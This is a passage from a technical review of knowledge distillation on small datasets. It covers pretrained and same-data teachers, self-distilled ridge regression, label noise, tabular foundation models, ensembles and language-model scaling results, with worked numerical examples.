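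The CIFAR-100 teacher had trained on the same images it labelled for the student, but its outputs still contained plenty of useful information. Lanzillotta and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.1 to 100 and found that higher temperatures gave larger gains, particularly when the student had little data. The gains shrank when they replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most likely class, again most with small training sets. This is expected, because a teacher's most likely class for an image it has memorised is nearly always the label the student would have had anyway.

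To look for the teacher's influence inside the student, the researchers measured how similarly each network's last hidden layer represented pairs of inputs, then compared these similarities across networks. On images, distilled students resembled their teacher more than label-trained students did, and this resemblance correlated with the gain in accuracy. Distilled students that started from different random weights also resembled one another. The distilled students stayed ahead when only the final layer of each student was retrained on the full dataset, so their advantage lay mostly in the earlier layers.

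Language models didn't follow this pattern. Distillation improved their perplexity, but the distilled students often resembled the teacher less than students trained on labels did. Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that distillation may work differently for text. High temperatures may also matter less for text. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues got their best language-model students at a temperature of 1. This may be because the next word is often uncertain, so the teacher already spreads its probability over several words without softening.

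Distillation also helped students that were larger than their teachers, so a smaller model size can't explain these gains. On CIFAR-10, a teacher with 150,000 parameters helped a student with 11.5 million until the student had about 70% as much data as the teacher. On the book data, a teacher with 27 million parameters helped a student with 110 million until the student had about 8% as much data as the teacher.

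Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that the point where training on labels catches up with distillation is inversely proportional to the student's size relative to the teacher's. Their results don't fit this rule across datasets. The student that was 77 times larger than its teacher should have stopped benefiting from distillation much sooner than the one that was 4 times larger, but it benefited for longer. Their results within each dataset are consistent with a weaker version, in which a relatively larger student stops benefiting sooner.

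Once students had more data than the teacher, training on labels worked better than distillation. On the enlarged CIFAR-10, where students had up to 20 times the teacher's data, distilled students levelled off slightly above the teacher's accuracy. A better teacher raises this limit. Vision transformer students, which learn poorly from few images, gained more from a stronger teacher of a different design than from a transformer teacher that reached only 80% accuracy.

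Distillation can need less data without needing less computing, because the teacher has to process every training example. On the book data, this made distillation less efficient than label training for two of the three teachers tested.

### When to use the teacher itself

In practice, a teacher trained on outside data is usually a downloaded pretrained model. Lanzillotta and colleagues took image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which contains millions of photographs, and retrained only the final layer on each of six smaller datasets. They then trained students on the same images, apparently from random weights. The table gives accuracy on held-out images and, for the students, the spread over runs.

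| Dataset | Training images | Student on labels | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1,020 | 35.8 ± 1.4 | 41.4 ± 1.6 | 86.6 |
| Textures | 1,880 | 28.4 ± 2.5 | 37.0 ± 6.0 | 67.4 |
| Aircraft | 6,667 | 53.4 ± 4.3 | 54.7 ± 1.9 | 45.2 |
| Caltech objects | 7,810 | 71.6 ± 1.0 | 74.0 ± 0.8 | 94.0 |
| Cars | 8,144 | 70.2 ± 1.5 | 73.8 ± 0.7 | 55.0 |
| Food | 75,750 | 81.8 ± 0.3 | 75.1 ± 0.3 | 70.8 |

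On flowers, distillation added 5.5 points, but the student still trailed the teacher by 45. Distillation closed only 11% of the gap between label training and the teacher on flowers, 22% on textures and 10% on Caltech objects. If the teacher can be run on these three tasks, it is better to use it directly, because retraining its final layer takes little computation and works far better than distilling into a new network.

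On cars, the distilled student beat its teacher by 19 points, but the label-trained student beat the teacher by 15, so distillation accounts for less than four points. The teacher's frozen layers were probably not suited to telling one model of car from another. Still, a teacher with 55% accuracy improved a student that would have reached 70% without it. On aircraft, the gain of 1.3 points is well within the variation between runs.

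Distillation hurt the student only on the Food dataset. With labels for 75,750 images, the student scored 11 points higher than the teacher, and copying the teacher lowered its score by almost seven points. A simple check before distilling is therefore to train the student on labels and compare it with the teacher on held-out examples. If the student is already well ahead and has plenty of data, the teacher's mistakes are likely to outweigh its help.

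The table doesn't include fine-tuning all the layers of the pretrained model, a comparison most developers would want. On cars, full fine-tuning might well have beaten both students. A small pretrained model fine-tuned on the labels would be another strong competitor. In Gurgurov and colleagues' experiments on language encoders, the student's inherited weights mattered much more than distillation. The case for distilling is strongest when the teacher is too slow or too large to use and no good small pretrained model exists.

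### Tables with a few hundred rows

Medical and business data often come as tables, with a row for each patient or customer. The best models for small tables are now large transformers pretrained on many other tables, real or synthetic. To make a prediction, such a model reads the labelled training rows along with the new row. This usually requires a graphics processor, which many hospitals don't have.

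Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) distilled six tabular foundation models into LightGBM, a fast method that combines many small decision trees, in *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*. They used 19 health datasets with 299 to 9,105 rows. To keep each teacher from having access to the labels it was predicting, they used the cross-fitting that Dao and colleagues recommend, splitting the data into five parts.

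Across the 16 two-class datasets, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.853 when trained on labels and 0.860 to 0.865 when trained on a teacher's outputs. The teachers scored 0.864 to 0.875, so the distilled models kept about half of the teachers' lead over label-trained LightGBM. The distilled models also gave more reliable probabilities than label-trained LightGBM. They made a prediction in 7 milliseconds on a CPU, while the fastest teacher took 187 milliseconds on a GPU.

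But the gain was small, and nobody had tuned the baselines for each dataset. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, reached an AUC of 0.857 when trained on the labels. Distillation into a small neural network did worse, with an AUC of at most 0.795. In a test on five of the datasets, the same network scored 0.863 when trained on hard labels and 0.829 with the full distillation procedure. The results depend heavily on the kind of student, and a teacher's probabilities can make the student worse on clean data with few columns.

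Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, repeated the exercise on 153 datasets from many fields. XGBoost, another tree method, had an average AUC of 0.872 when trained on labels and 0.882 when distilled from the best teacher, which itself scored 0.908. In the smallest of their three detailed examples, with 391 training rows, a tree model trained on labels scored 0.750, the teacher 0.763 and the distilled student 0.768. These differences are too small to trust on one dataset of this size, particularly since each experiment ran only once. On a dataset with 1,558 columns, the label-trained model beat the teacher by 0.006 and the student by 0.028.

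This larger study also shows why cross-fitting matters for these teachers. When a teacher's input includes the labelled rows it is predicting, it puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the given label, so the student learns nothing new. Distillation may be more useful with far fewer rows. *TabDistill* (Dissanayake and Dutta, 2025) distilled pretrained transformers into small neural networks using only a few labelled examples. The students beat ordinary neural networks, XGBoost and logistic regression trained on the same data, and sometimes beat the teacher.

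### Whether students match their teachers

In the linear case, the student copies the teacher perfectly given enough examples. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested whether deep networks do the same. They measured agreement, the share of test examples on which student and teacher choose the same class.

On an easy task, recognising handwritten digits, the researchers trained a small network on 200 examples, reaching about 85% accuracy. They then distilled it into a network with the same architecture, using hundreds of thousands of unlabelled images. The student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test digits and, as one would expect of such a close copy, was no more accurate.

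On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer student copied a teacher of the same architecture poorly, agreeing with it on less than 80% of test images even with 50,000 additional synthetic training images. Adding more images raised agreement but lowered accuracy, because the student had been more accurate than its teacher and was becoming more like it. Stanton and colleagues point out that a student can outperform its teacher only by failing to copy it.

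*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* examines why distilled students often disagree with their teachers. Student and teacher had the same architecture, so lack of capacity was not the cause, and training on different images helped only slightly. In one test, teachers were trained on half of CIFAR-100. Students distilled on the other half agreed with the teachers more often than students distilled on the teachers' half, but they were less accurate. Fresh examples therefore do not always make better students, despite the theoretical case for cross-fitting.

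The student failed to match its teacher mainly because of the training process. A 20-layer student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on only 79% of its own training images after 300 passes over the data, and on 83% after 5,000. A student that started from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights reached almost 100% agreement if the teacher's share was at least 37.5%, but not if it was 25% or less. A perfect solution exists, but gradient descent usually doesn't find it. In the linear case, gradient descent always finds the teacher's weights once it has enough examples.

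Stanton and colleagues concluded that copying the teacher more closely does not always produce a better student. On small datasets, however, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that students which agreed more with their teacher also gained more over training on labels. This held across several datasets and data sizes, although agreement never reached 100%. The two findings are compatible because a student has little to gain from closely copying a teacher trained on the same data, but can gain a lot from a much more accurate teacher trained on ten times as much.

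Accurate models agree with each other anyway, so the correlation doesn't prove that copying causes the gain. Stanton and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate. A 55% accurate model can agree with it on at most 60% of cases, while a 75% accurate model must agree on at least 70%, even if neither was trained to imitate it. They therefore also measured how well a teacher agreed with another teacher's students, and often found almost as much agreement as with its own students. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared distilled students with label-trained ones, which can't separate imitation from a general rise in accuracy. They also found that higher temperatures made students match the teacher less closely on training images but improved their accuracy on new ones.

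### Where the advantage ends

*High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) derives when training on a teacher's outputs can beat training on true labels in the smallest-weights regression that Hastie and colleagues studied. The teacher's outputs contain as much random noise as the true labels, so the teacher can't help by removing noise, as it does in Phuong and Lampert's set-up. Any gain must come from the rule it teaches.

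With more examples than parameters, no teacher in this model does better than the true labels. With fewer examples than parameters, a suitable teacher does better than both the true labels and a teacher that follows the true rule exactly. The student's preference for small weights makes it underestimate the important features, and the signal from unimportant features, which it has too few examples to learn, acts like additional noise. The best teacher compensates by exaggerating the weights of the important features and shrinking those of the unimportant ones. If all features vary equally, no compensation is needed and the true rule is the best teacher.

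Suppose the variance of the ith feature falls as 1/i², so the tenth feature has a hundredth of the first's variance. By the formulas of Ildiz and colleagues, the best teacher for a student with 300 examples exaggerates roughly the first 190 features. A simpler teacher that only drops features should keep about the first 297. If each feature's contribution to the answer falls as 1/i^1.5 and there is no noise, the best teacher cuts the student's error by about 38% and the simpler one by about 36%. Without a teacher, the student would need about 2.6 times as many examples to reach the same error as with the best teacher.

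The percentage stays the same as the dataset grows, because a teacher lowers the learning curve without making it steeper. Designing such a teacher also requires knowing the true rule, and no developer knows it. When Ildiz and colleagues used three small image classifiers to teach a much larger pretrained network on CIFAR-10, the large network did better than its teachers but worse than it did when trained on the labels.

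Busbridge and colleagues found a similar limit in language models. Beyond some point, a better teacher makes a given student worse, because the teacher's outputs become too hard for the student to imitate. The team trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on web text, always giving the teacher different text from the student. They then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, to within about 1%, from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's own loss. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

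Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation produced better models than ordinary training when text was limited, but ordinary training always did better with enough text. Even with unlimited text and parameters, a distilled student's loss only approaches its teacher's, while a model trained directly on text doesn't have this limit. Larger students need more text to learn well on their own, so ordinary training takes more text to overtake distillation. The researchers also counted the computing power used to train the teacher. If no teacher exists yet and a developer wants only one student, ordinary training produces a better model with the same computing power.

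"Modest" here still means billions of words, so we can't draw precise conclusions from these results about 300 emails. Fine-tuning shows the same pattern at a smaller scale. Liu and colleagues found that the advantage of distillation narrowed as the number of instruction-response pairs grew. At 150,000 pairs, a student with 8 billion parameters did better when trained on the reference answers than on the teacher's outputs. They suspect this happened because the teacher and student had trained on the same pairs, which left the student little new to learn. Distillation from a stronger teacher trained on additional instructions still produced substantial gains on the full training set.

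## Teachers trained on the same small dataset

A teacher trained on the same data as its student adds no new information about the task, so any gain must come from how the student fits the data. Self-distillation, in which the teacher and student have the same architecture, isolates this effect best because it also rules out an effect of model size. Theorists have derived its effect exactly for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

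### Distilling a ridge regression into itself

Ridge regression minimises the squared error on the training set plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Its fit splits into directions, which are combinations of features that vary independently across the training examples. If d measures how strongly the inputs vary along a direction, ridge regression takes the part of the labels that follows this direction and multiplies it by

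s = d / (d + λ)

Without a penalty, s is 1 and the model fits the labels as closely as it can. With a penalty of 10, s is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for directions of strength 90, 10 and 2.5.

A student with the same features and penalty then fits the teacher's predictions. The teacher has already multiplied each direction by s, and the student does so again, for a total factor of s². The three factors fall from 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04. The student removes a tenth of what the teacher left in the strongest direction and four fifths of what it left in the weakest.

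| Model | Strong direction | Middle direction | Weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, penalty 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Student trained on the teacher's predictions | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Label training, penalty 20 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Tenth model in a chain, each trained on the one before | 0.35 | 0.001 | almost 0 |
| Endless chain with a weight of 0.25 on the labels | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

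The student differs from a ridge model with a larger penalty because it shrinks weak directions more relative to strong ones. Doubling the penalty scales each direction by 1/(1 + 2c), where c is λ/d, while distillation scales it by 1/(1 + 2c + c²). The extra c² is tiny for strong directions and large for weak ones.

Whether distillation helps here depends on which input directions carry the signal. Suppose a dataset has 16 examples with label noise of variance 1, and its inputs have one strong direction, five middle ones and ten weak ones. The true values vary only along the strong direction, with a total squared size of 20. If a model keeps a fraction s of the labels' component along a direction, that direction adds (1 − s)² times its squared signal, plus s² for the noise, to the expected squared error at the 16 inputs. The total error is 2.66 for the teacher and 1.71 for the student. Training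 directly on the labels with the best possible penalty, about 21, gives an error of 2.01, so distillation does better in this example.

If the same amount of signal is spread evenly over the five middle directions, the teacher's error is 7.5 and the student's is 12.2, because the student now removes signal along with the noise.

### Too many rounds, and the role of the true labels

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett proved a general version of this result in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (2020). Each round of self-distillation limits the solution to fewer of the patterns it could use, which can reduce overfitting at first but causes underfitting after enough rounds. In the table, the tenth model has lost about two thirds of the strong direction and almost all of everything else. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the model's predictions approach zero.

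Mixing the true labels back in prevents this collapse. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even Your Teacher Needs Guidance*, analysed chains in which every model trains on a weighted average of the true labels, with weight α, and the previous model's predictions. The factor for each direction then follows the rule

new factor = s · ((1 − α) · previous factor + α)

If α stays fixed between 0 and 1, the chain converges to an ordinary ridge regression with penalty λ/α. For example, λ = 10 and α = 0.25 give a penalty of 40, which produces the last row of the table. Training once on the labels with this larger penalty gives the same model. A long chain therefore can't beat ridge regression with a well-tuned penalty, and any advantage must come from the early rounds.

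Borup and Andersen illustrated this with 11 noisy points from a sine curve. When each model trained only on the previous one's predictions, the fit improved at first, but then the curve flattened towards zero. With α = 0.25, the curve changed much less from round to round. When they chose the best α in each round, the first distillation brought nearly all the benefit and later ones hardly changed the curve. Choosing α this way requires separate validation examples, which are hard to spare when there are only 11 points.

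They also tried the method with a 50-layer image network on CIFAR-10. Estimating α in each round worked about as well as searching for the best fixed value and needed far fewer training runs. For a chain of five models and ten candidate values, estimating α takes 9 runs, while the search takes 41.

### When a student can beat a well-tuned penalty

Distillation can easily improve on a teacher trained with no penalty or a poorly chosen one. A stricter test is whether it can outperform a model trained on the labels with the best penalty.

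Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, answered this for a single round. Their student has the teacher's penalty and trains on a mixture of labels and teacher predictions. Write w for the weight on the teacher's predictions, which is 1 − α in the loss used so far. They let w take any value, including negative ones and ones above 1. Let R(λ) be the teacher's error on new data, R′(λ) its slope as the penalty increases, and D(λ) the average squared difference between the teacher's predictions and those of a student trained with w = 1. Then the best weight and the improvement over the teacher are

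best w = −(λ/2) · R′(λ) / D(λ)

reduction in error = (λ²/4) · R′(λ)² / D(λ)

The reduction is greater than zero whenever the slope isn't zero, so the right mixture improves every ridge teacher that a small change in penalty could improve. The proof makes almost no assumptions about the data and holds even when the new examples come from a different distribution than the training set.

The slope matters because a small amount of distillation has the same effect as a slightly larger penalty. Distillation changes a direction's factor from s to s², a change of −s(1 − s). Raising the penalty slightly changes the factor at a rate of −s(1 − s)/λ, so the two changes are in the same proportion in every direction. If the penalty is too small, distillation helps and the best w is positive. If the penalty is too large, the best w is negative, and the student trains on labels pushed away from the teacher's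 predictions. This restores some of the signal that the teacher shrank too much.

At the teacher's best penalty the slope is zero and distillation adds nothing. A student of a teacher with some other penalty may still do better, as in the example with 16 examples, where the teacher's penalty was about half the best one. Dang and colleagues give a sufficient condition, which is that the teacher's error curve must bend sharply enough at its best penalty:

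D(λ) < (λ²/2) · R″(λ)

The condition held on two of the four real datasets tested, blog post comments and air quality, and distillation beat the best penalty on both. It failed for crime rates and for CIFAR-10 images represented by a pretrained network, where distillation did no better than the best penalty. When all directions are equally strong and the signal is spread randomly among them, a tuned ridge regression is the best possible predictor, so no student can beat it.

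Distillation can also make up for poor tuning. In one case, with five times as many examples as features and a signal twice as strong as the noise, a teacher trained with almost no penalty has an error 2.7% above the best possible, and its best student comes within 0.01% of the best possible.

These results assume the best w, which depends on the error on new data. Dang and colleagues estimate this error from the training set alone by increasing each model's training errors to account for its flexibility. This avoids setting examples aside, which is useful when there are few. But they prove the estimate accurate only as the numbers of examples and features both grow large. With a few hundred examples, an error in w could cancel out a small gain.

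### Noisy labels

Distillation from a teacher trained on the same data is most promising when many labels are wrong. *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) splits the error of a self-distilled ridge regression into bias and variance. As w rises from 0 to 1, the variance caused by label noise falls and the bias rises, so the best w increases with the amount of noise. Under heavy noise the best w can exceed 1, which moves the student's targets past the teacher's predictions, away from the labels. In the 16-example dataset the best w is about 1.15, which lowers the error slightly further, from 1.71 to 1.69.

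They also found a condition under which distillation beats the best penalty. The condition holds, for example, if stronger directions always carry more of the signal. But they also constructed a problem in which no amount of noise makes distillation better than a tuned penalty.

To test the effect of noise, Das and Sanghavi replaced some labels in image datasets with random wrong ones. They kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a new final layer on the labels to get the teacher, then trained the student's final layer on the teacher's probabilities alone (w = 1). The table gives the student's gain over its teacher in percentage points of accuracy.

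| Share of labels replaced | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +1.12 |

With the original labels, the student did slightly worse than its teacher on all three datasets. The gains rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. They were also largest on Caltech-256, which has about 100 training images per class, compared with 500 for CIFAR-100 and 750 for Food-101. The variance argument predicts this, although the datasets differ in other ways.

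Weights above 1 increased the gain further. With half the Caltech-256 labels replaced, raising w from 1 to 1.5 increased the gain from 8.5 points to 10.0. With a different pretrained network, the gain rose from 2.0 points at w = 1 to 5.9 at w = 3.5. The main experiments used the same penalty for every dataset and noise level. A model trained with half its labels wrong probably needs a larger penalty, so some of these gains may only make up for one that was too small.

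Das and Sanghavi also analysed classification with two classes, where the mechanism is easier to see. Suppose 40% of the labels in each class are flipped. If a complaint is labelled "not a complaint", its label pushes the teacher's prediction towards 0, while similar emails, most of which are labelled correctly, push it towards 1. The teacher may give the email a 0.45 probability of being a complaint, which is still wrong but much closer to the truth than the label's 0. The student trains on 0.45 instead of 0, so the similar emails need to raise its prediction only a little further to take it past 0.5.

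In this model, the teacher gets every flipped example wrong and the student gets them all right over a certain range of noise levels. Below that range both are right, and above it both are wrong. For one choice of penalty, the theorem guarantees the student's advantage when between 37.5% and 46.1% of labels are flipped, which is more noise than most real datasets have. The proof also assumes unlimited data and that all examples in a class are equally similar.

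### More than one round

Pareek, Du and Oh extended the analysis of ridge regression to several rounds of self-distillation in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024). They measured the gains when the signal is suitably aligned with the directions in the data and the developer tunes the penalty and the weight in every round.

More rounds can help because each one adds an adjustable weight. After three rounds, the factor for a direction is a mixture of s, s², s³ and s⁴, and the developer can choose any proportions that add up to 1. The 16-example dataset has only three different strengths, so three rounds are enough to give every direction its ideal factor: 0.95 for the strong direction and 0 for the others. The error would fall to 0.95, less than half the error with the best penalty.

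This is an upper limit on the benefit, because reaching it would require the developer to know which directions carry the signal. The weights would also be extreme, with one round putting a weight of more than 20 on the labels, and nobody could estimate them reliably from 16 noisy labels. In practice, repeated rounds with cautious weights are more likely to perform about as well as a single round or a better penalty.

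### Inheriting the teacher's tuning

Saglietti and Zdeborová (2020), in *Solvable Model for Inheriting the Regularization through Knowledge Distillation*, showed that a linear classifier can benefit from its teacher's regularisation without being regularised itself. Their data form two overlapping clouds, one of which contains 20% of the examples. The teacher uses all the measurements and the student only half of them, so the student can't copy the teacher exactly.

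A student trained on the labels without a regularisation penalty overfitted. A student trained on a regularised teacher's probabilities, also without a penalty, had a lower test error. When there were plenty of examples, the penalty that worked best for the teacher also produced the best student. The student benefited from the teacher's tuning through distillation, even though it was a different model and its training never used the penalty directly.

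But this didn't make the student better than one trained directly with its own tuned penalty. With 4.5 examples per measurement, the two did about equally well. With 1.5, direct regularisation was clearly better, because the distilled student has no penalty and is closer to its double-descent peak. When the researchers also gave the student a penalty and varied the mixture of labels and teacher outputs, the best mixture only matched the tuned penalty. If the student's penalty was too heavy, the best weight on the teacher was zero.

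Saglietti and Zdeborová found one exception. For this problem, a simple average of the training examples, with the sign reversed for one class, is the best classifier anyone can build from the data, and penalised logistic regression never matches it. A student of a teacher this accurate came close to the best possible error for its size and clearly beat a student with a tuned penalty. However, for the calculation they replaced the average with an equally accurate teacher whose errors are unrelated to the student's training examples, which makes it more like a teacher trained on outside data. Still, the result suggests that a same-data teacher might be worth having when it learns in a way that suits the problem and the student can't be trained that way directly.

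### Correcting the teacher's tuning

A student with its own penalty can also correct a teacher whose penalty was too small. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) trained a ridge teacher on noisy labels, then a ridge student on new inputs labelled by the teacher. When all directions are equally strong and the true weights have a total squared size of 1, the best penalty for the teacher is σ² · p/n, where σ² is the noise variance, p the number of features and n the number of labelled examples. With 200 features, 300 emails and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.67.

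If the teacher's penalty is at or above this value, the student can't beat the teacher with any penalty. If the teacher's penalty is lower, a student with more examples than features beats the teacher as long as the student's own penalty is above zero and not too large. A student with fewer examples than features needs a penalty within a narrower range, and for some teachers no penalty works.

This is compatible with the improvements that Dang and colleagues proved for teachers with too heavy a penalty, because Moniri and Hassani's students see only the teacher's predictions. Those students can shrink the teacher's weights further but can't recover signal that the teacher lost, whereas a negative w recovers some of it from the true labels. Dang and colleagues also found that when all directions are equally strong, a student refitted on the teacher's own inputs does at least as well as one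 trained on new inputs that the teacher labelled.

### Exaggerating what gradient descent already does

Gradient descent that stops early regularises a model even without a penalty. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, showed that distillation strengthens this effect too. In linear regression, gradient descent learns the strong directions faster than the weak ones. After training time t, the factor for a direction of strength d is

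1 − exp(−d · t)

The student's factor is the teacher's factor multiplied by the factor from the student's own training. If both models train until t = 3, the teacher's factors are 0.95 for a strong direction with d = 1 and 0.26 for a weak one with d = 0.1, and the student's are 0.90 and 0.07. Stopping the teacher earlier, when its strong factor is 0.90, would leave its weak factor at 0.21, three times the student's. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that whenever the student and teacher have learned a strong direction equally well, the student has learned the weaker ones less.

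They also looked for the effect in neural networks. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the student's weights moved towards their final values along the strong directions even faster than the teacher's did. Across more than 20 pairings of networks with image or text datasets, students usually exaggerated their teachers' confidence or lack of it. On images, the student was typically less confident than the teacher where the teacher was unsure, and on text it was often more confident where the teacher was sure. This happened even when the two networks had the same architecture.

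This could explain the puzzle Stanton and colleagues raised, that students with the same architecture as their teachers fail to copy them and yet predict better. A student that departs from its teacher mostly by dropping weak, noisy patterns can predict better as a result. But the datasets were mostly large, and the proof covers only linear regression. If the weak patterns carry the signal, the exaggeration does harm, as a penalty would.

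### When distillation only saves time

If both models train for long enough without a penalty, every factor in these formulas approaches 1 and the student's advantage disappears. In *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation*, Xie, Schmidt and Duchi proved that the advantage also disappears for smaller students and for generalised linear models, a wider class that includes linear and logistic regression. In their setup, the teacher uses all the features and the student uses only some of them. Without a penalty, the student ends up with exactly the same weights whether it trains on the teacher's predictions for a dataset or on the dataset's labels.

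In a small example, three training points have measurements of −1, 0 and 1 and labels of 1, 2 and 6. The teacher fits a straight line by least squares, which predicts 0.5, 3 and 5.5. The student can only predict one constant, so it learns the mean of its targets. That mean is 3 for both the labels and the teacher's predictions, so distillation does not change the student here.

The three labels are the coordinates of a point in space. The teacher's possible predictions form a plane, and the student's form a line within that plane. Least squares finds the closest point by dropping a perpendicular. Going from the labels to the plane and then from there to the line leads to the same point as going straight to the line.

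A similar argument works for logistic regression, though without such a simple picture. Suppose 40 emails contain the word "refund" and 30 of them are complaints. When an unpenalised logistic regression that uses this word finishes training, its complaint probabilities for those 40 emails add up to exactly 30. Fitting a student's weight for the word requires only this total, which is the same whether the student trains on the labels or on the teacher's probabilities. The same is true of every feature they share.

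With a penalty on the weights, the teacher's total for each word no longer matches the true total but falls short by an amount proportional to the word's weight. The student is trained on the teacher's outputs, so it has the same shortfall plus another from its own penalty. In ridge regression, this second shortfall is exactly the extra shrinkage from s to s².

Distillation does change the speed of training, because the teacher's predictions remove most of the label noise from each step. Xie and colleagues proved that, for large enough datasets, the student's average weights settle more closely around the solution after the same large number of steps. The advantage grows with the noise in the labels and is negligible when the labels are almost certain. In a second model, which approximates a large matrix by a much simpler one, distillation again led to the same solution and, under certain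 conditions, reached it in fewer steps.

### How far this applies to small networks

Small neural-network problems violate most of the assumptions behind this result. It requires an unregularised teacher, but developers almost always use weight penalties, dropout or early stopping, so distillation can help or harm. It also requires the student to use a subset of the teacher's features, whereas a small network learns its own. Finally, the student must train on the teacher's unmodified probabilities, and a temperature above 1 changes the totals that the proof relies on.

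The result also holds only when the model has a single best fit. With 300 emails and 1,000 word features, a logistic regression can almost certainly separate the two classes perfectly, and its weights then grow without limit. Its probabilities approach the labels, as they do for any teacher that has memorised its data, so the student again gains almost nothing. The same is true of an unpenalised linear regression with more features than examples.

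Xie and colleagues mostly tested training speed. They fitted logistic regressions to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and gave the students 100, 300 or 500 of the 784 components of each image. At every size, the distilled students came close to the final solution in fewer steps than students trained on labels. On artificial data with ten features, distillation worked best with initial step sizes at least ten times larger than the best ones for label training. These experiments measured the distance to the solution that both methods share, so they can't show a difference in accuracy on new data.

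They also trained a small language model, GPT-2 small, on 13 collections of web text sorted by how hard the next word was to predict. The model reached the same loss on held-out text in fewer steps with distillation than without it, and the advantage was greatest on the least predictable text. But the teacher, GPT-2 medium, had trained on 6.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the student on only 2.48 billion, so the two did not train on the same data.

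When a model trains on each piece of text only once, reaching a given loss in fewer steps also means reaching it with less data, so faster training is hard to distinguish from better generalisation. On a small dataset, the model trains on the same examples many times, and a faster start helps only if training stops early. Short runs, like the failed BERT runs that Mosbach and colleagues diagnosed, can end before a model has learned even its training examples. After so few steps, a distilled student might look better than a label-trained one only because it learned faster. A developer can check this by training the label baseline with several regularisation penalties, each time until its held-out score stops improving, before comparing it with the student.

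## Several teachers trained on one small text corpus

A developer can also train several teachers on the same small dataset and average their outputs before distilling. The average is usually more accurate than a typical single teacher, so the student may gain more than it would from learning from one teacher. Most tests of this method on small text corpora come from the BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train language models on as few as ten million words.

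### Why averaging helps

Two networks with the same design and training data end up different if they start from different random weights. Some of their errors are then peculiar to one network, and averaging partly cancels these. Suppose each of K networks has variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is

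v · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

If each network's variance v is 0.10 and the correlation ρ between networks is 0.6, averaging two networks reduces the variance to 0.08, four to 0.07 and ten to 0.064, without changing the bias. Adding more networks can't reduce the variance below 0.06, because they all learned the same accidental patterns from the same training set. Whatever the correlation, the second network provides half of the possible reduction, and a third brings the total to two thirds.

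The formula assumes that the networks are equally good. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls unequal reliability the central difficulty in distilling from several teachers. For example, if two unrelated networks have variances of 0.10 and 0.40, their average has a variance of 0.125, which is higher than the better network's 0.10.

Timiryasov and Tastet trained four small GPT-2 language models on ten million words. The models had 10 million parameters each and differed only in their starting weights. Their average loss on held-out text was 3.77, and averaging their raw scores reduced it to 3.66, which is about 10% lower perplexity. The average also did one to two points better on a grammar test. But this method requires running all four models for each prediction, and distillation can train a single model to reproduce their average.

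### Networks that find only some of the features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) explain the benefit differently in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They argue that many inputs contain several features, each enough to classify the input, and that each network learns only some of these features.

Suppose a network has to tell cars from cats, and each class has two useful features, such as wheels and headlights for cars. In 80% of images both features are visible, and in the other 20% only one is. A network quickly learns one feature for each class, which is enough to classify 90% of the training images. Those images then have almost no effect on further training. The remaining 10% are too few to teach the network the second feature, so it memorises them. It ends up with 100% accuracy on the training images and 90% on new ones.

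Which feature a network learns depends on its random starting weights, so an average of several networks will probably include both features of each class and can classify all the images. The average's soft labels also contain more information than a single network's. Suppose a car's headlights look slightly like a cat's eyes. The average gives an image of the car a high score for "car" and a small one for "cat", but a network that recognises cats only by their ears gives "cat" a score of zero. To match the average on the training images, the student has to learn the features it would otherwise skip.

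Allen-Zhu and Li proved a version of this for a two-layer network and a large number of classes. If a share μ of the examples show only one feature, a single network has a test error of about 0.5μ. Averaging enough networks reduces the error to at most 0.01μ, and a student distilled from that average on the same training set also has an error of at most 0.01μ. A student distilled from a single network of the same design has an error of at most 0.26μ. It combines its teacher's feature with the one it would have learned anyway, but half the time these are the same, so the error is only halved. In the example, where μ is 20%, it falls from 10% to about 5%.

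They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracy for two designs.

| Design | One network | Average of ten | Ten trained jointly as one | Student of the average | Student of one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.7 | 76.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 | 73.1 |
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 73.2 | 79.0 | 78.1 |

Training ten networks jointly as one large model gave worse results than training a single network, so the advantage of the ensemble average doesn't come from its greater size. A student distilled from the average kept about half of that advantage. But a student distilled from one network did almost as well, so at least two thirds of the gain from distillation didn't require an ensemble.

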